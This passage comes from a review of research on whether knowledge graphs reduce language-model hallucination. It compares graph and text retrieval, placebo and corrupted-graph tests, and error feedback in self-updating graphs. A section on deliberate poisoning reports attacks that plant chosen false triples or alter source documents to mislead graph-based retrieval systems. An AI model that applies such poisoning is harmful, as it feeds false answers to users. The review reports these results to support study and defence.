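| GPT-5.2 | 21.3 | 100 | 31.2 | 100 |

In the mixed test, the graph added 68 to 78 points on the novel facts and nothing on the known ones. The researchers had chosen known facts that the models reliably get right, and all four models scored 100% on them without the graph, so this half of the test shows only that the graph did no harm.

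The questions were also simple lookups, and a program with no language model answered all of them correctly by querying the graph. The large gains therefore show that the models can use a fact when a clean graph supplies exactly the one they need, but not how they would perform with a graph that is incomplete or returns many irrelevant facts.

In a further experiment, Mandarapu and Kunkunuru tested whether the facts had to come from a graph. They wrote 40 novel facts into text documents and asked 80 questions about them. Accuracy was 20% without the documents and 100% when the prompt contained the relevant passage. It was also 100% when a model first extracted the facts into a graph, so the gain came from the information rather than its graph form.

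The graph method used fewer language model calls. It made 40, one to extract each fact, and answered later questions about the same fact with a lookup. The text method called the model for all 80 questions, but it had the advantage of not having to search for the right passage, which the researchers put in the prompt.

Models can sometimes answer correctly about facts newer than their training data. The US Food and Drug Administration approved 13 of the tested drugs in 2026, after most of the models had been trained. Without the graph, the models still chose the right one of these drugs for a condition about 84% of the time. They could often infer a drug's use from its name, since endings such as "-penem" and "-trelvir" indicate a class of drug. The clearest exception was pivekimab sunirine, a treatment for a rare blood cancer, whose name gives no hint of its use. The models got it right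 in one of 12 attempts without the graph, while the graph lookup gave the correct answer.

Both authors work for Samyama, the company that makes the graph engine they tested. Their finding that PrimeKG brought no improvement goes against the company's interest. Their advice to use graphs for private and recent data serves that interest, and is based mostly on tests with fictional facts. They leave a test on a real private clinical graph to future work.

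### Separating the information from the graph

*Improving Factuality in LLMs via Inference-Time Knowledge Graph Construction* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar comparison using general questions. Before answering, a model writes a small graph from memory, which it can then correct and extend using Wikipedia and Google Search. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 4 Scout, an open model from 2025, on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that its creators chose because they were difficult for GPT-4.

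| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 11.7% |
| Graph from the model's memory | 14.1% |
| Text retrieval from Wikipedia | 16.6% |
| Graph corrected and extended by search | 37.1% |

Organising the model's own knowledge as a graph added 2.4 points, and outside information added another 23. The graph method had a large lead over text retrieval, but this is not evidence that the graph form helped, because the graph method could search Google as well as Wikipedia, up to five times, while the text method searched only Wikipedia.

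Having more of the correct answers in the graph did not always improve accuracy. With search, the share of correct answers that appeared in Gemini 2.5 Flash's graph rose from 22.6% to 49.4%, but the model's accuracy fell from 25.3% to 23.5%. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 24.9% to 43.3% on the same questions.

*A Benchmark to Understand the Role of Knowledge Graphs* (2023), by Juan Sequeda and colleagues, reports that GPT-4 answered questions about an insurance database with 16% accuracy when it worked directly with the SQL database and 54% when it worked with a knowledge-graph version of the same data. The graph version came with an ontology and mappings that supplied business context, so the comparison does not show how much of the 38-point gain GPT-4 would have achieved with the SQL database and the same context in plain text.

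The researchers worked at data.world, which sells a data catalogue built on a knowledge graph, and they conclude that investing in knowledge graphs makes such systems more accurate. They tested one model from 2023 on data that was already structured, so the result provides little evidence about extracting facts from text.

### Graph retrieval compared with text retrieval

A graph can help with an answer by supplying facts for the prompt or by helping the system find passages that an ordinary search would miss. *Controlled Evaluation of Graph and Multimodal Augmentation in RAG* (2026) tests these roles separately. Graph facts taken from passages the system has already retrieved can help only by making the same evidence easier to use.

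*RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) compared several graph systems with ordinary text retrieval. GPT-4o mini extracted the graphs from the documents, and Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, answered the questions. Most questions in Natural Questions need one fact, while most in HotpotQA and MultiHop-RAG require combining facts from several passages. MultiHop-RAG also includes questions whose answers are not in the documents, for which the correct response is that there is not enough information. The table gives F1 for Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and accuracy for MultiHop-RAG.

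| Material retrieved | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | MultiHop-RAG, all questions | MultiHop-RAG, unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text passages | 64.8 | 60.0 | 67.0 | 96.0 |
| Triples | 34.3 | 25.0 | 41.2 | 98.7 |
| Triples and their source text | 50.3 | 42.6 | 48.5 | 97.3 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, local search | 63.0 | 61.7 | 69.0 | 80.1 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, global search | 54.5 | 45.2 | 64.4 | 19.3 |
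| HippoRAG2 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 70.3 | 85.7 |

Text retrieval did best on questions about single facts, but the best graph systems did better by about three points on questions that combine facts. HippoRAG2 uses its graph to find passages and then gives the model the original text. Microsoft's local search supplies descriptions of entities and their relations, along with summaries of small groups of entities, while its global search supplies only summaries of large groups.

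Extracted triples alone did much worse, mainly because they left out too much. Only about 66% of the correct answers on HotpotQA and Natural Questions appeared as entities in the extracted graphs. On HotpotQA, the retrieved triples contained the answer for 39% of the questions, compared with 89% for the retrieved passages. When an extraction system misses a fact, answers that depend on it are lost unless the original text is also available.

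This study's closest measure of hallucination is how often the model answered unanswerable questions. It answered 4% of them with text passages, 14% with HippoRAG2, 20% with Microsoft's local search and 81% with Microsoft's global search. So a system can answer more questions correctly overall and still invent more answers when it should decline.

Part of the graph systems' advantage came from longer prompts. On MultiHop-RAG, Microsoft's local search retrieved an average of 9,770 tokens, while the text system retrieved 3,631. Han and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the larger Llama 3.1 70B, giving the text system enough extra passages to make the lengths similar.

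| Material retrieved | All questions | Inference | Comparison | Temporal | Unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text passages | 65.77 | 94.85 | 56.31 | 25.73 | 91.36 |
| More text passages | 71.01 | 95.96 | 59.58 | 43.74 | 88.70 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG, local search | 71.17 | 92.03 | 60.16 | 49.06 | 88.70 |

The extra text closed 97% of the overall gap. The graph system still did better on questions about the order of events, but worse on inference questions, which ask the system to identify something from several clues. The extra text and the graph material both made the model slightly more likely to answer unanswerable questions, by exactly the same amount, so the amount of context seems to explain those errors better here than the graph does.

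The two methods often succeeded on different questions. In the test with the smaller model, only the graph system was right on 13.6% of the MultiHop-RAG questions, and only text retrieval was right on 11.6%. Giving the larger model both kinds of material improved on the better single method by 6.4%. Building the graph took 5,560 seconds with Microsoft's system, compared with 135 seconds for a text index.

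### Later comparisons and the choice of graph system

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found a similar division in *When to use Graphs in RAG*, using a newer set of questions about novels and medical guidelines. GPT-4o mini generated the answers. The table shows accuracy for three of the graph systems and for text retrieval in which a second model reordered the results by relevance.

| System | Novels, single facts | Novels, complex reasoning | Medicine, single facts | Medicine, complex reasoning |
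|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text retrieval | 60.9 | 42.9 | 64.7 | 58.6 |
| HippoRAG2 | 60.1 | 53.4 | 66.3 | 62.0 |
| LightRAG | 58.6 | 49.1 | 63.3 | 61.3 |
| Microsoft GraphRAG | 49.3 | 50.9 | 38.6 | 47.0 |

HippoRAG2 scored 10 points higher than text retrieval on complex questions about novels, but only three points higher on complex questions about medicine. Microsoft's system did worse than text retrieval on both kinds of medical question. A result for one graph system therefore does not reliably predict the result for another. HippoRAG2 also used about 1,000 tokens per question, nearly as few as text retrieval, while Microsoft's local search used nearly 39,000.

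The benchmark may favour graphs on the harder questions because Xiang and colleagues turned the documents into a structured ontology and generated questions from connected parts of it. A system that builds a similar structure may find the connections needed to answer these questions more easily than those needed for questions that people ask.

Most of these tests let the system search only once, but recent models can read the results and search again. *Do We Still Need GraphRAG?* (Fan, Xue and colleagues, 2026) compared text and graph retrieval under both conditions. Repeated searching improved text retrieval substantially and narrowed graph retrieval's lead, especially when the model had been trained to search. Graph retrieval kept an advantage on complex questions that combine several facts. Single-search tests may therefore overstate how much a graph would add to a current system that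 can search repeatedly.

### What an ontology adds to the answers

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested in *OMD-GraphRAG* whether ontology-guided extraction leads to better answers on MultiHop-RAG. They put an ontology in the extraction prompt and discarded triples whose types broke its rules. They added the remaining triples to a text retrieval system that used Qwen3-235B, a large open model from 2025. A language model judged how relevant each answer was and how much of the correct answer it covered. The F1 in the table combines these two scores, so it is not comparable with F1 for extraction.

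| Question type | Text retrieval | With ontology-guided triples |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | 89.48 | 89.96 |
| Comparison | 74.62 | 77.77 |
| Temporal | 58.39 | 66.21 |
| All three | 75.60 | 78.77 |

The gain of 3.17 points came almost entirely from relevance, which rose from 70.43% to 76.07%. Coverage of the correct answer barely changed, going from 81.60% to 81.67%. Each figure comes from a single run.

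The experiment does not isolate the effect of the ontology, because the improved system had both an ontology and retrieved triples, while the baseline had neither. Testing a system with triples extracted without the ontology would have separated the two effects. Retrieving summaries of groups of entities raised F1 to 79.03, and using triples and summaries together gave 78.92. Since the combination did no better than summaries alone, much of the benefit may come from giving the model almost any additional material.

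Wang and colleagues also excluded the unanswerable questions, because no retrieved passage can be correct for them. Han and colleagues found that several graph systems did worse than text on such questions, so the exclusion could hide an increase in invented answers.

The choice of baseline matters even more. In the paper's main comparison, the full system leads Dify, a text retrieval tool that scored 50.03, by 28.89 points. The researchers' own text baseline scored 75.60 on the same benchmark, so nearly 26 of those 29 points reflect the difference between two text systems.

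### When inaccurate graphs win comparisons

An ontology can improve scores for answers even when much of it is wrong. *Scientific knowledge graph and ontology generation using open large language models* (Oarga, Hart and colleagues, 2026) extracted a graph and an ontology, in the form of a hierarchy of terms, from 20 papers on single-atom catalysts. It used Microsoft's method to answer 50 questions with and without the hierarchy. Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the answers and judged those with the hierarchy more comprehensive on 49 questions and more direct on 34. But two experts checked a sample of the hierarchy's relations and found only 64.5% correct.

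A control with a random hierarchy suggests that correct relations explain only part of the improvement. The random hierarchy won on comprehensiveness for 20 of the 50 questions, compared with 30 for the generated one. With so few questions, the difference is weak evidence that the accuracy of the relations matters. Extra links, correct or not, may have helped by changing how the system grouped and summarised the terms.

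Model judges are also unreliable for these comparisons. Han and colleagues had GPT-4o compare meeting summaries based on text retrieval with summaries based on Microsoft's graph-based local search. It judged the graph-based summary more comprehensive 97% of the time in one order and 12% in the other. GPT-5.4 was less sensitive to order, at 44% and 12%. An experiment that shows the answers in only one order could therefore reach the opposite conclusion if the order were reversed.

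### Whether better extraction gives better answers

If extraction errors make answers less accurate, a more accurate extractor should help. Han and colleagues tested this by using GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o mini to build the graph. When Llama 3.1 70B answered the MultiHop-RAG questions, accuracy rose from 71.17% to 75.08%. With the 8B model, it fell slightly, from 69.01% to 68.74%. Only the larger model seems to have been able to use the richer graph.

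Both answering models invented more answers when they used the graph built by GPT-4o. Accuracy on unanswerable questions fell from 88.70% to 81.06% with the 70B model and from 80.07% to 70.43% with the 8B model. A graph with more facts can make an answer look better supported than it is.

Other results differ on how much extraction matters. In the system described in *RAGU* (2026), changing the extraction model's size from 3 billion to 14 billion parameters moved the accuracy of medical answers by at most about 1.5 points. By contrast, *Is GraphRAG Needed?* (2026) reports that retrieval with a graph extracted from documents did worse than ordinary retrieval from those documents, and suggests the graph's low quality as the reason. An existing graph gave better results than the extracted one. Unlike the benchmark OKGQA, none of these experiments deliberately damaged a graph, so they compare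 graphs that differ in size, coverage and wording as well as accuracy.

### How extraction errors distort network statistics

A question-answering system can often answer correctly despite an error in its graph, because most questions use only a few triples and the original text may still be available. Errors are more likely to affect analyses that count entities or study the structure of a whole network. *Understanding the Effect of Knowledge Graph Extraction Error on Downstream Graph Analyses*, by Erica Cai and Brendan O'Connor, measures how much extraction errors distort the results of such analyses.

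Cai and O'Connor used 15 social registers, books that list members of the elite and their clubs. The books covered Denver in 1931, 13 areas of the southern United States in 1951, and Rhodesia in 1963. Four text-recognition systems read the scanned pages, and seven language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 8B, extracted who belonged to which club. This gave 28 graphs for each book, which they compared with a correct graph made by hand. The table shows the average bias in five statistics, grouped by the F1 of the extraction.

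| Statistic | F1 0.92 or higher | F1 0.84–0.92 | F1 0.76–0.84 | F1 0.40–0.76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of disconnected parts | +46.7% | +71.6% | +179.2% | +269.7% |
| Number of communities | +12.6% | +25.6% | +71.7% | +133.7% |
| Share of possible memberships present | −5.1% | −9.0% | −17.2% | −34.5% |
| Share of possible pairs of people with a club in common | −4.6% | −13.6% | −20.5% | −40.1% |
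| Average number of clubs per person | −0.9% | −3.6% | −4.5% | −6.7% |

The errors made the networks look more fragmented than they were. A misspelled club name creates a new node and separates some members from the rest. Two people who belong to the same club may then appear unconnected. In the worst case, Llama 3 8B produced 123% too many nodes for the Rhodesian register, while Claude Sonnet produced 5% too few from the same scanned text.

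Cai and O'Connor examined 280 incorrect triples from each of three books, and entirely made-up names accounted for at most 4% of the errors in any book. In the Denver book, 67% contained a minor spelling error, and another 19% combined two names into one. In the Tennessee book, the most common error, at 49%, was choosing the wrong person or club from those already in the graph. An analyst's network could therefore be badly distorted even if the hallucination rate were low.

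Cai and O'Connor suggest an F1 of about 0.92 as a threshold for reliable analysis, because the average error for most statistics was below 8% at that level. The number of disconnected parts was still off by 47%, and the sizes of individual clubs by an average of 15%. The average number of clubs per person had a much smaller error, even in the least accurate graphs, so the acceptable extraction error depends on the statistic.

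Many extraction results fall far short of this threshold, including GPT-4o's on the cyber threat reports in Hakim and Song's audit. The social registers are an easier case because they involve one type of relation and list each person's clubs beside the name. The exact figures may not hold for other graphs, but there is little reason to expect a more complicated task to produce less distortion at the same F1.

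Analysts who lack a correct graph sometimes simulate errors to estimate the bias. Cai and O'Connor found that common simulations were misleading. In the least accurate group, adding and removing links at random raised the share of possible memberships by 24.6%, whereas real errors lowered it by 34.5%. Adding false nodes also lowered the share, but by 62.7%. Real extraction produces a mix of errors, while each simulation included only one kind of false link.

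The errors suggest that graph context in the form of a list of known clubs and their alternative names could help a model correct misspellings and connect members to the right node, though this study did not test it. It would do less for errors in which the model chose the wrong club from the list. Comparing the network statistics with and without such a list would show whether grounding improves the analysis, which a higher F1 alone cannot establish.

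## Tests with irrelevant, corrupted and poisoned graphs

With several older models, random facts improved results about as much as matching facts did, so the gain doesn't show that the models used the facts. Prompted models from 2024 did better on a stricter test. Graph facts cut the share of unsupported statements in GPT-4o's answers from 45% to 24%, and most of the benefit disappeared once about half of the graph was wrong. Deliberate corruption does far more damage than random errors. Adding at most 20 chosen triples per question to graphs of about 4,200 triples lowered F1 by 5 to 32 points.

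### Why a graph needs a placebo

Graph context changes a prompt in several ways. It adds text, shows the model names and labels in a useful format, and may lead it to spend longer on the answer. A comparison with a plain prompt cannot separate these effects from the effect of the facts. A placebo can, because it has the same length and format but contains wrong or irrelevant material. For the sentence about Novartis and Chiron, a placebo might be five triples about a Danish shipping company. The total gain then splits into two parts:

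matching − none = (matching − placebo) + (placebo − none),

where each word stands for the score in that condition. Only the first bracket is evidence for the facts. The second can be large. In the tests by Munnangi and colleagues, definitions of terms from a different text produced at least half of GPT-4's gain.

Placebos can also mislead. Facts about other entities may contain the answer by chance, which inflates the placebo's score. False facts about the right entities may confuse the model, which lowers the placebo's score and makes the first bracket too large. A study therefore needs all three conditions.

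### Random facts in trained models

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the Knowledge Injection Frameworks*, compared matching and random facts on 12 datasets, several of which test extraction. They trained and tested each model with facts about the entities in the text, then with facts drawn at random from the same graph, and in some cases with random numbers. Most of the models were small BERT-type networks, now many generations old. The table shows F1 for some of the extraction tests.

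| Task and network | No graph | Matching facts | Random facts | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical names, K-BERT | 92.5 | 94.00 | 93.89 | 93.79 |
| Financial names, K-BERT | 86.1 | 87.49 | 87.35 | 87.15 |
| Disease names, KeBioLM | 89.1 | 88.46 | 88.91 | – |
| Relations in TACRED, ERNIE | 66.00 | 63.79 | 63.73 | – |
| Relations in FewRel, BERT with concepts | 84.89 | 87.34 | 83.43 | – |

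In the first four rows, matching facts were never more than 0.14 points better than random ones. Fu and colleagues suggest that the networks treated the facts as noise, which can help training as slightly altered copies of the training examples do. The scores without a graph come from earlier publications, so small differences from them may also reflect how each team trained its network.

The last row is an exception. In that test, the researchers replaced detailed facts with the entity's type and a broader concept, such as "cat" and "animal" for an entity called Grumpy Cat. Matching concepts scored 3.9 points higher than random ones and 2.5 points higher than no graph, which fits the earlier argument that types narrow down the possible relations. Accuracy was also higher with concepts in a small trial with ChatGPT on TACRED, at 92% compared with 88% with or without ordinary triples, but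 the trial had no random condition.

A network that trains on random facts can learn to ignore them. *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (Raman, Chan and colleagues, 2020) instead corrupts the graph after the networks have trained with a correct one. The networks answer multiple-choice commonsense questions, using BERT for the text and a second network for ConceptNet, a graph of everyday facts. The table shows the accuracy of one of them, MHGRN, after the researchers changed every link in the graph.

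| Graph | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| None (text network only) | 53.4 | 62.0 |
| Original | 57.2 | 68.0 |
| Relations swapped between facts | 53.4 | 67.3 |
| Objects replaced with wrong ones | 52.2 | 67.0 |
| All but ten links deleted | 51.0 | 67.6 |
| Relations replaced by a trained program | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| Graph's contribution set to zero | 54.0 | 66.4 |

On OpenBookQA, the network kept nearly all of its six-point gain with only ten links left. It kept 4.4 points even when the researchers replaced the graph network's output with zeros, so most of the gain must have come from changes that training made elsewhere in the system. On CommonsenseQA, ordinary corruption removed the whole gain. CommonsenseQA's questions were written from ConceptNet, which may be why correct links mattered more there.

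The trained program did less damage because Raman and colleagues rewarded it for keeping accuracy high while making the facts implausible. Its result shows that a nonsensical graph can work almost as well as the original, but not that ordinary errors are harmless.

### Random triples in prompts

Baek and colleagues tested eleven prompted models, all from 2023 or earlier, on questions about entities in Freebase or Wikidata. Their method, KAPING, prompts the model with the question and the ten triples most similar to it. The control used ten random triples about the same entities. The table shows the percentage of answers that contained a correct entity.

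| Dataset | Average, no triples | Average, random | Average, retrieved | GPT-3 175B, no triples | GPT-3 175B, random | GPT-3 175B, retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebQSP, Freebase | 29.6 | 37.2 | 47.9 | 63.6 | 65.9 | 73.9 |
| WebQSP, Wikidata | 32.9 | 38.3 | 50.7 | 67.6 | 60.6 | 69.6 |
| Mintaka, Wikidata | 26.2 | 28.2 | 32.3 | 56.3 | 51.6 | 56.9 |

On average, random triples produced 30% to 42% of the gain from retrieved ones. The random triples were an imperfect control, because a set of ten contained the answer for 11% to 25% of the questions, depending on the dataset, compared with 25% to 64% for the retrieved triples.

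The results were different for GPT-3 175B, the strongest model. On the two Wikidata datasets, random triples lowered its accuracy by 7.0 and 4.8 points, while retrieved triples raised it by only 2.0 and 0.5 points. The break-even argument implies this pattern for a model that can already answer many of the questions without added triples. Baek and colleagues also had the models generate relevant facts themselves before answering, which lowered average accuracy on all three datasets.

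### A placebo test on a current model

In *The Copy Ceiling*, O'Hare (2026) ran a similar test on Qwen3.8-27B, an open model from 2026. The 57 questions were about an ontology of technical concepts that language models had written under O'Hare's direction. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 0 to 5.

| Context in the prompt | Gain over no context | Share of key names in the context |
|---|---|---|
| Correct entries | +0.81 | 86% |
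| Correct entries, shuffled | +0.75 | 86% |
| Correct entries, main names masked | +0.75 | 18% |
| Entries about other concepts | +0.63 | 29% |
| Fluent filler | +0.60 | 17% |

All five kinds of context gave a statistically significant gain, and the irrelevant entries gave more than three quarters of the gain from the correct ones. The difference between correct and irrelevant entries was 0.15 points (95% interval −0.13 to +0.45), so the test is too small to show whether the facts mattered. Part of the gain over no context may also come from the larger output limit the model had in the five conditions with context.

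The effect of correct entries may depend on how specialised the question is, which the average does not show. On the 24 most specialised questions, correct entries scored 0.61 points higher than either irrelevant entries or filler, while on the other 33 they scored slightly lower. This would fit Mandarapu and Kunkunuru's finding that graphs help with facts a model has not learned, but neither difference remained significant after O'Hare corrected for the number of comparisons.

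In a separate experiment, O'Hare added another control by scoring the context itself as if it were the answer. Ten models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash, named 27% of the correct concepts without the ontology and about 92% with it. A verbatim copy of the context would have scored 96%. Copying alone could therefore explain the 65-point rise, though a model that reasoned its way to the same names would get the same score.

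The context also suppressed correct answers. In 760 cases, the correct name was missing from the context. The models supplied it 12.1% of the time without context, but only 0.4% of the time with it. A model judge confirmed 71 of the 92 answers counted as correct without context and none of the three with it. An instruction to treat the context as authoritative may have contributed. If an extractor behaved the same way, it would miss facts that are in a document but not in the graph, which are often the facts its users want most.

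### OKGQA with a clean graph

In *Can Knowledge Graphs Make Large Language Models More Trustworthy?*, Sui, He and colleagues (2025) introduced OKGQA, a benchmark for measuring hallucination in long answers. They built it from 850 questions and later extended it to 2,050. The questions ask a model to describe, explain, predict, compare or evaluate something, such as why Nixon chose to resign in 1974. For each question, the researchers took the part of DBpedia within two links of the entities it mentioned and reduced it to an average of 48 nodes and 152 links.

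The tests measured hallucinations with FActScore and SAFE, which split each answer into single statements and check each one. FActScore checks the statements against Wikipedia, while SAFE has a language model look for support through Google Search. Both give the percentage of supported statements, so a higher score means fewer hallucinations.

The system could retrieve graph facts in three forms. Triples are separate facts highly similar to the question. Paths are chains of linked facts that start from a relevant entity. A subgraph is a connected piece of the graph that includes as many relevant nodes and links as possible without growing too large. The table gives the results for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, both from 2024.

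| Material in the prompt | GPT-4o, FActScore | GPT-4o, SAFE | Llama, FActScore | Llama, SAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 55.3 | 82.5 | 45.1 | 79.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning, several attempts | 53.2 | 79.0 | 45.1 | 76.0 |
| Wikipedia text | 69.5 | 87.4 | – | – |
| Triples | 72.5 | 89.2 | 62.4 | 85.4 |
| Paths | 75.6 | 90.2 | 65.4 | 86.3 |
| Subgraph | 75.3 | 90.8 | 65.4 | 86.1 |

Adding graph paths reduced the share of GPT-4o's statements that were unsupported from 44.7% to 24.4%, as measured by FActScore. Adding subgraphs reduced it from 17.5% to 9.2%, as measured by SAFE. Both reductions are nearly half, but the first removes about 20 unsupported statements per 100 and the second only about eight. Having the model reason more without outside facts did not help.

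Using Wikipedia text produced about 70% of the largest FActScore gain. The remaining six points may overstate the graph's advantage, because the text system also reasoned step by step, which alone slightly lowered GPT-4o's score. DBpedia also takes its facts from Wikipedia, the source FActScore checks against.

The test conditions also favoured the graph because Sui and colleagues chose questions that DBpedia could help answer. Both measures ignore omissions, so a model could score higher by saying less. That probably doesn't explain the gain here, because GPT-4o mini rated GPT-4o's answers more comprehensive with subgraphs (77%) than without (65%).

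Adding paths raised FActScore by 19 to 20 points for all five models tested, from Gemma 2 9B to GPT-4o, whereas the break-even argument would predict a smaller gain for stronger models. But even GPT-4o had an error rate of 45% without paths, so we can infer little from these results about a model that makes few errors.

### OKGQA with a contaminated graph

Sui and colleagues then corrupted a growing share of the links, using methods that Raman and colleagues had introduced. They swapped relations between facts, replaced relations with wrong ones, attached facts to the wrong entities, or deleted links.

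Scores fell as contamination increased. When about half of the links were corrupt, triples and paths became less useful than step-by-step reasoning without a graph. Replacing relations harmed triples and paths most, and they then kept their advantage only while fewer than 40% of the links were wrong. Subgraphs gave the highest scores throughout, perhaps because a connected piece of the graph contains enough correct facts to outweigh some of the false ones.

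These models therefore depended much more on the graph's content than did the networks Raman and colleagues tested on OpenBookQA. The corrupted graphs still supplied names and a familiar format, yet the benefit disappeared. The threshold is close to the break-even point calculated earlier for GPT-4o on ClashEval. The true threshold on OKGQA probably allows slightly less corruption than the researchers' comparison implies, because step-by-step reasoning scored below a plain prompt.

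Sui and colleagues argue that a graph such as Wikidata is unlikely to be half wrong, so it should still reduce hallucinations. This is reasonable if errors are spread evenly, but a graph with a low overall error rate can still be unreliable on a particular subject, especially if someone has tampered with it.

### Deliberate poisoning

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *RAG Safety*, measured how much a few well-chosen false triples harm four systems that answer questions using facts retrieved from Freebase. They added at most 20 false triples to each question's graph of about 4,200, an increase of less than 0.5%. As a control, they added 20 random false triples instead. The table shows the F1 of the answers.

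| System and dataset | Clean graph | Random false triples | Chosen false triples |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoG, WebQSP | 70.3 | 67.4 | 38.1 |
| RoG, CWQ | 54.9 | 49.8 | 36.5 |
| SubgraphRAG, WebQSP | 66.9 | 66.1 | 50.2 |
| SubgraphRAG, CWQ | 49.7 | 47.4 | 41.8 |
| GCR, WebQSP | 71.1 | 70.1 | 63.9 |
| GCR, CWQ | 52.3 | 50.0 | 46.9 |
| G-retriever, WebQSP | 52.4 | 52.2 | 46.3 |

Random triples lowered performance by at most five points, while chosen ones lowered it by up to 32. On WebQSP, the share of questions for which RoG gave exactly the right set of answers fell from 46% to 9%. The risk therefore depends much more on how many false facts reach the prompt than on their overall share of the graph. In this test, the systems retrieved at least one chosen triple for more than 90% of the questions.

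A stronger language model gave little protection. With RoG's retrieval unchanged, GPT-4 lost 24 points of F1 and DeepSeek-V3 lost 25, compared with 18 for Llama 2 7B, which started from a lower score. All of these models are now old. In a more recent test, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost always followed a false sentence in the prompt, and that result gives no reason to expect newer models to resist much better.

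Zhao and colleagues did not test a dedicated defence. They suggest that GCR held up better than RoG because, in GCR, one model proposes answers and a second, general-purpose model chooses among them. But RoG still lost 20 points when GPT-3.5, which GCR also used, wrote RoG's final answers, so the choice of final model cannot explain the whole difference. An ontology would be a weak defence because the added triples contained only entities and relations already in the graph.

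If a system builds its graph from documents, an attacker may be able to corrupt the graph through those documents, without access to the graph itself. *GraphRAG under Fire* (2025) reports that an attack designed for ordinary text retrieval worked less well on GraphRAG, partly because building the graph often paraphrases or shortens the planted text. But *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (2025) found that changing a few words in the source documents could still distort the extracted entities and relations, and *KEPo* (2026) describes another attack designed for graphs of this kind. Once a false fact is in the graph, it can affect the answers to many later questions.

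### When a system reads from the graph it writes to

Accidental errors also persist when an extractor adds its output to the graph that supplies its context, which makes them more serious. For example, if a company's name is misspelled in the graph, the system may offer the misspelling as a candidate the next time the company appears, and the model may choose it.

A simple formula shows how such errors could accumulate. Suppose the graph stores each triple together with its source document as one record. Let e be the share of new records that are wrong because the model misread the text, and let x be the share of wrong records already in the graph. If reading from the graph adds repeated errors at c times x, the error rate of new records is e + c·x. As new records come to outnumber old ones, the graph settles at

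x = e / (1 − c).

If e is 2.4%, the rate Shi and colleagues measured, and c is 0.8, an invented value, 12% of the graph would end up wrong even though the model's own reading had not worsened.

The formula also shows why the type of check matters. If a comparison with the source text caught half of all errors before they entered the graph, x would settle at 2%. If a comparison with the graph caught half of the new errors and none of the repeated ones, x would settle at 6%. (Both figures ignore any correct records that the check removes.)

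O'Hare had Qwen3.8-27B extract claims from ten podcast episodes for an existing graph, with and without entries from the graph's ontology in the prompt. With the entries, the share of the model's terms that matched an existing page rose from 17% to 55%, and the number of claims fell from 170 to 125. Without them, GPT-5.6 matched 21% and Claude Opus 4.8 matched 27%. A match shows only that the model used the graph's vocabulary, and O'Hare did not check whether the claims were correct. If extracted terms are added to the graph and used in later prompts, this preference for existing terms could also keep new concepts out.

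O'Hare then inserted the claims into copies of the matching pages and had Gemini 3.1 Pro compare the two versions of each page without telling it which was the original. The pages got worse on average in all ten set-ups, with average changes between −0.44 and −1.04 on a scale from −2 to 2. A more careful editing method still made the pages worse. O'Hare suggests that narrow new facts dilute a well-developed page, so the damage may have had little to do with false claims. The test also covered only one round of insertion, so it cannot show whether errors build up.

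After this result, O'Hare turned off automatic insertion. The system now puts extracted claims on a separate page for each episode, with links to the topics they concern. This makes it possible to leave the claims out of later prompts until someone has checked them, which would break the loop. O'Hare has not measured whether the new arrangement works better.

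## Reports from systems in use and from literature reviews

Companies that ground extraction or question answering in a knowledge graph report good results, but rarely show how much the graph contributed. Apple reports 98.8% precision for a system that has extracted 19 million facts, although it did not test the system without its ontology. LinkedIn found that support staff resolved issues faster with a graph-based tool, but compared it with manual work. Literature reviews generally conclude that graphs reduce hallucinations. The best-known survey of the question lists individual gains without combining them and leaves out a contrary result from a paper it cites.

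### Nineteen million facts at Apple

Apple's system, ODKE+, puts ontology extracts in the prompt, uses the Grounder to check candidate facts against the source page, and finally ranks the candidates. Khorshidi and colleagues at Apple report that the system has run in production since May 2025 and has processed over 9 million Wikipedia pages, finding facts on 4 million of them.

An Apple team checks about 2,000 randomly chosen triples each week, and the system must keep a precision of at least 95% to stay in use. If the 98.8% figure comes from a sample of that size, its margin of error is about half a percentage point. But an error rate of 1.2% across 19 million facts would mean about 228,000 wrong ones. The system covers 195 relations, so a weekly sample contains only about ten triples per relation on average, and a much higher error rate in a rare relation could go unnoticed.

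Khorshidi and colleagues report that precision rose from 91% for the language model's raw output to 98.8% after comparison and ranking, and that the Grounder reduced hallucinated extractions by 35%. They do not give the hallucination rate before or after. Even if all the errors in the raw output had been hallucinations, a 35% cut would have lowered the error rate only from 9% to about 6%, so most of the improvement came from other steps.

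The paper doesn't test the system without the ontology extract, so the extract's contribution is unknown. It also doesn't report how many correct triples the Grounder and the ranking step discarded. The final precision may be calculated partly from facts that separate hand-written rules extracted from Wikipedia's infoboxes, which would raise the figure without any improvement in the language model's output.

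A comparison with Apple's earlier system would not isolate the ontology either, because many parts changed.

| | 2023 version | ODKE+ |
|---|---|---|
| Relations covered | Fewer than 50 | 195 |
| Finding source pages | Search and web crawl | Web crawl |
| Ontology in the prompt | Fixed | Selected for each entity type |
| Check by a second model | No | Yes |

*Open Domain Knowledge Extraction for Knowledge Graphs* (2023) reports that Apple used the language model's extractions only for evaluation and kept them out of the graph because of concerns about bias. Apple's newer system, ODKE+, provides 10% more facts that can answer users' queries than earlier pipelines did. In weekly blind comparisons, annotators prefer its answers to the existing ones about two-thirds of the time. These results suggest that the new system is better overall, but they don't show which change improved it.

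ODKE+ also has an easier task than many extractors. It starts with a known entity and reads that entity's Wikipedia page, so it does not have to work out which of several entities named Chiron the page is about, a step that caused errors in textToKnowledgeGraph. Apple's audits measure factual accuracy, so a triple could pass if it is true but not stated on the page.

### Time saved compared with manual work

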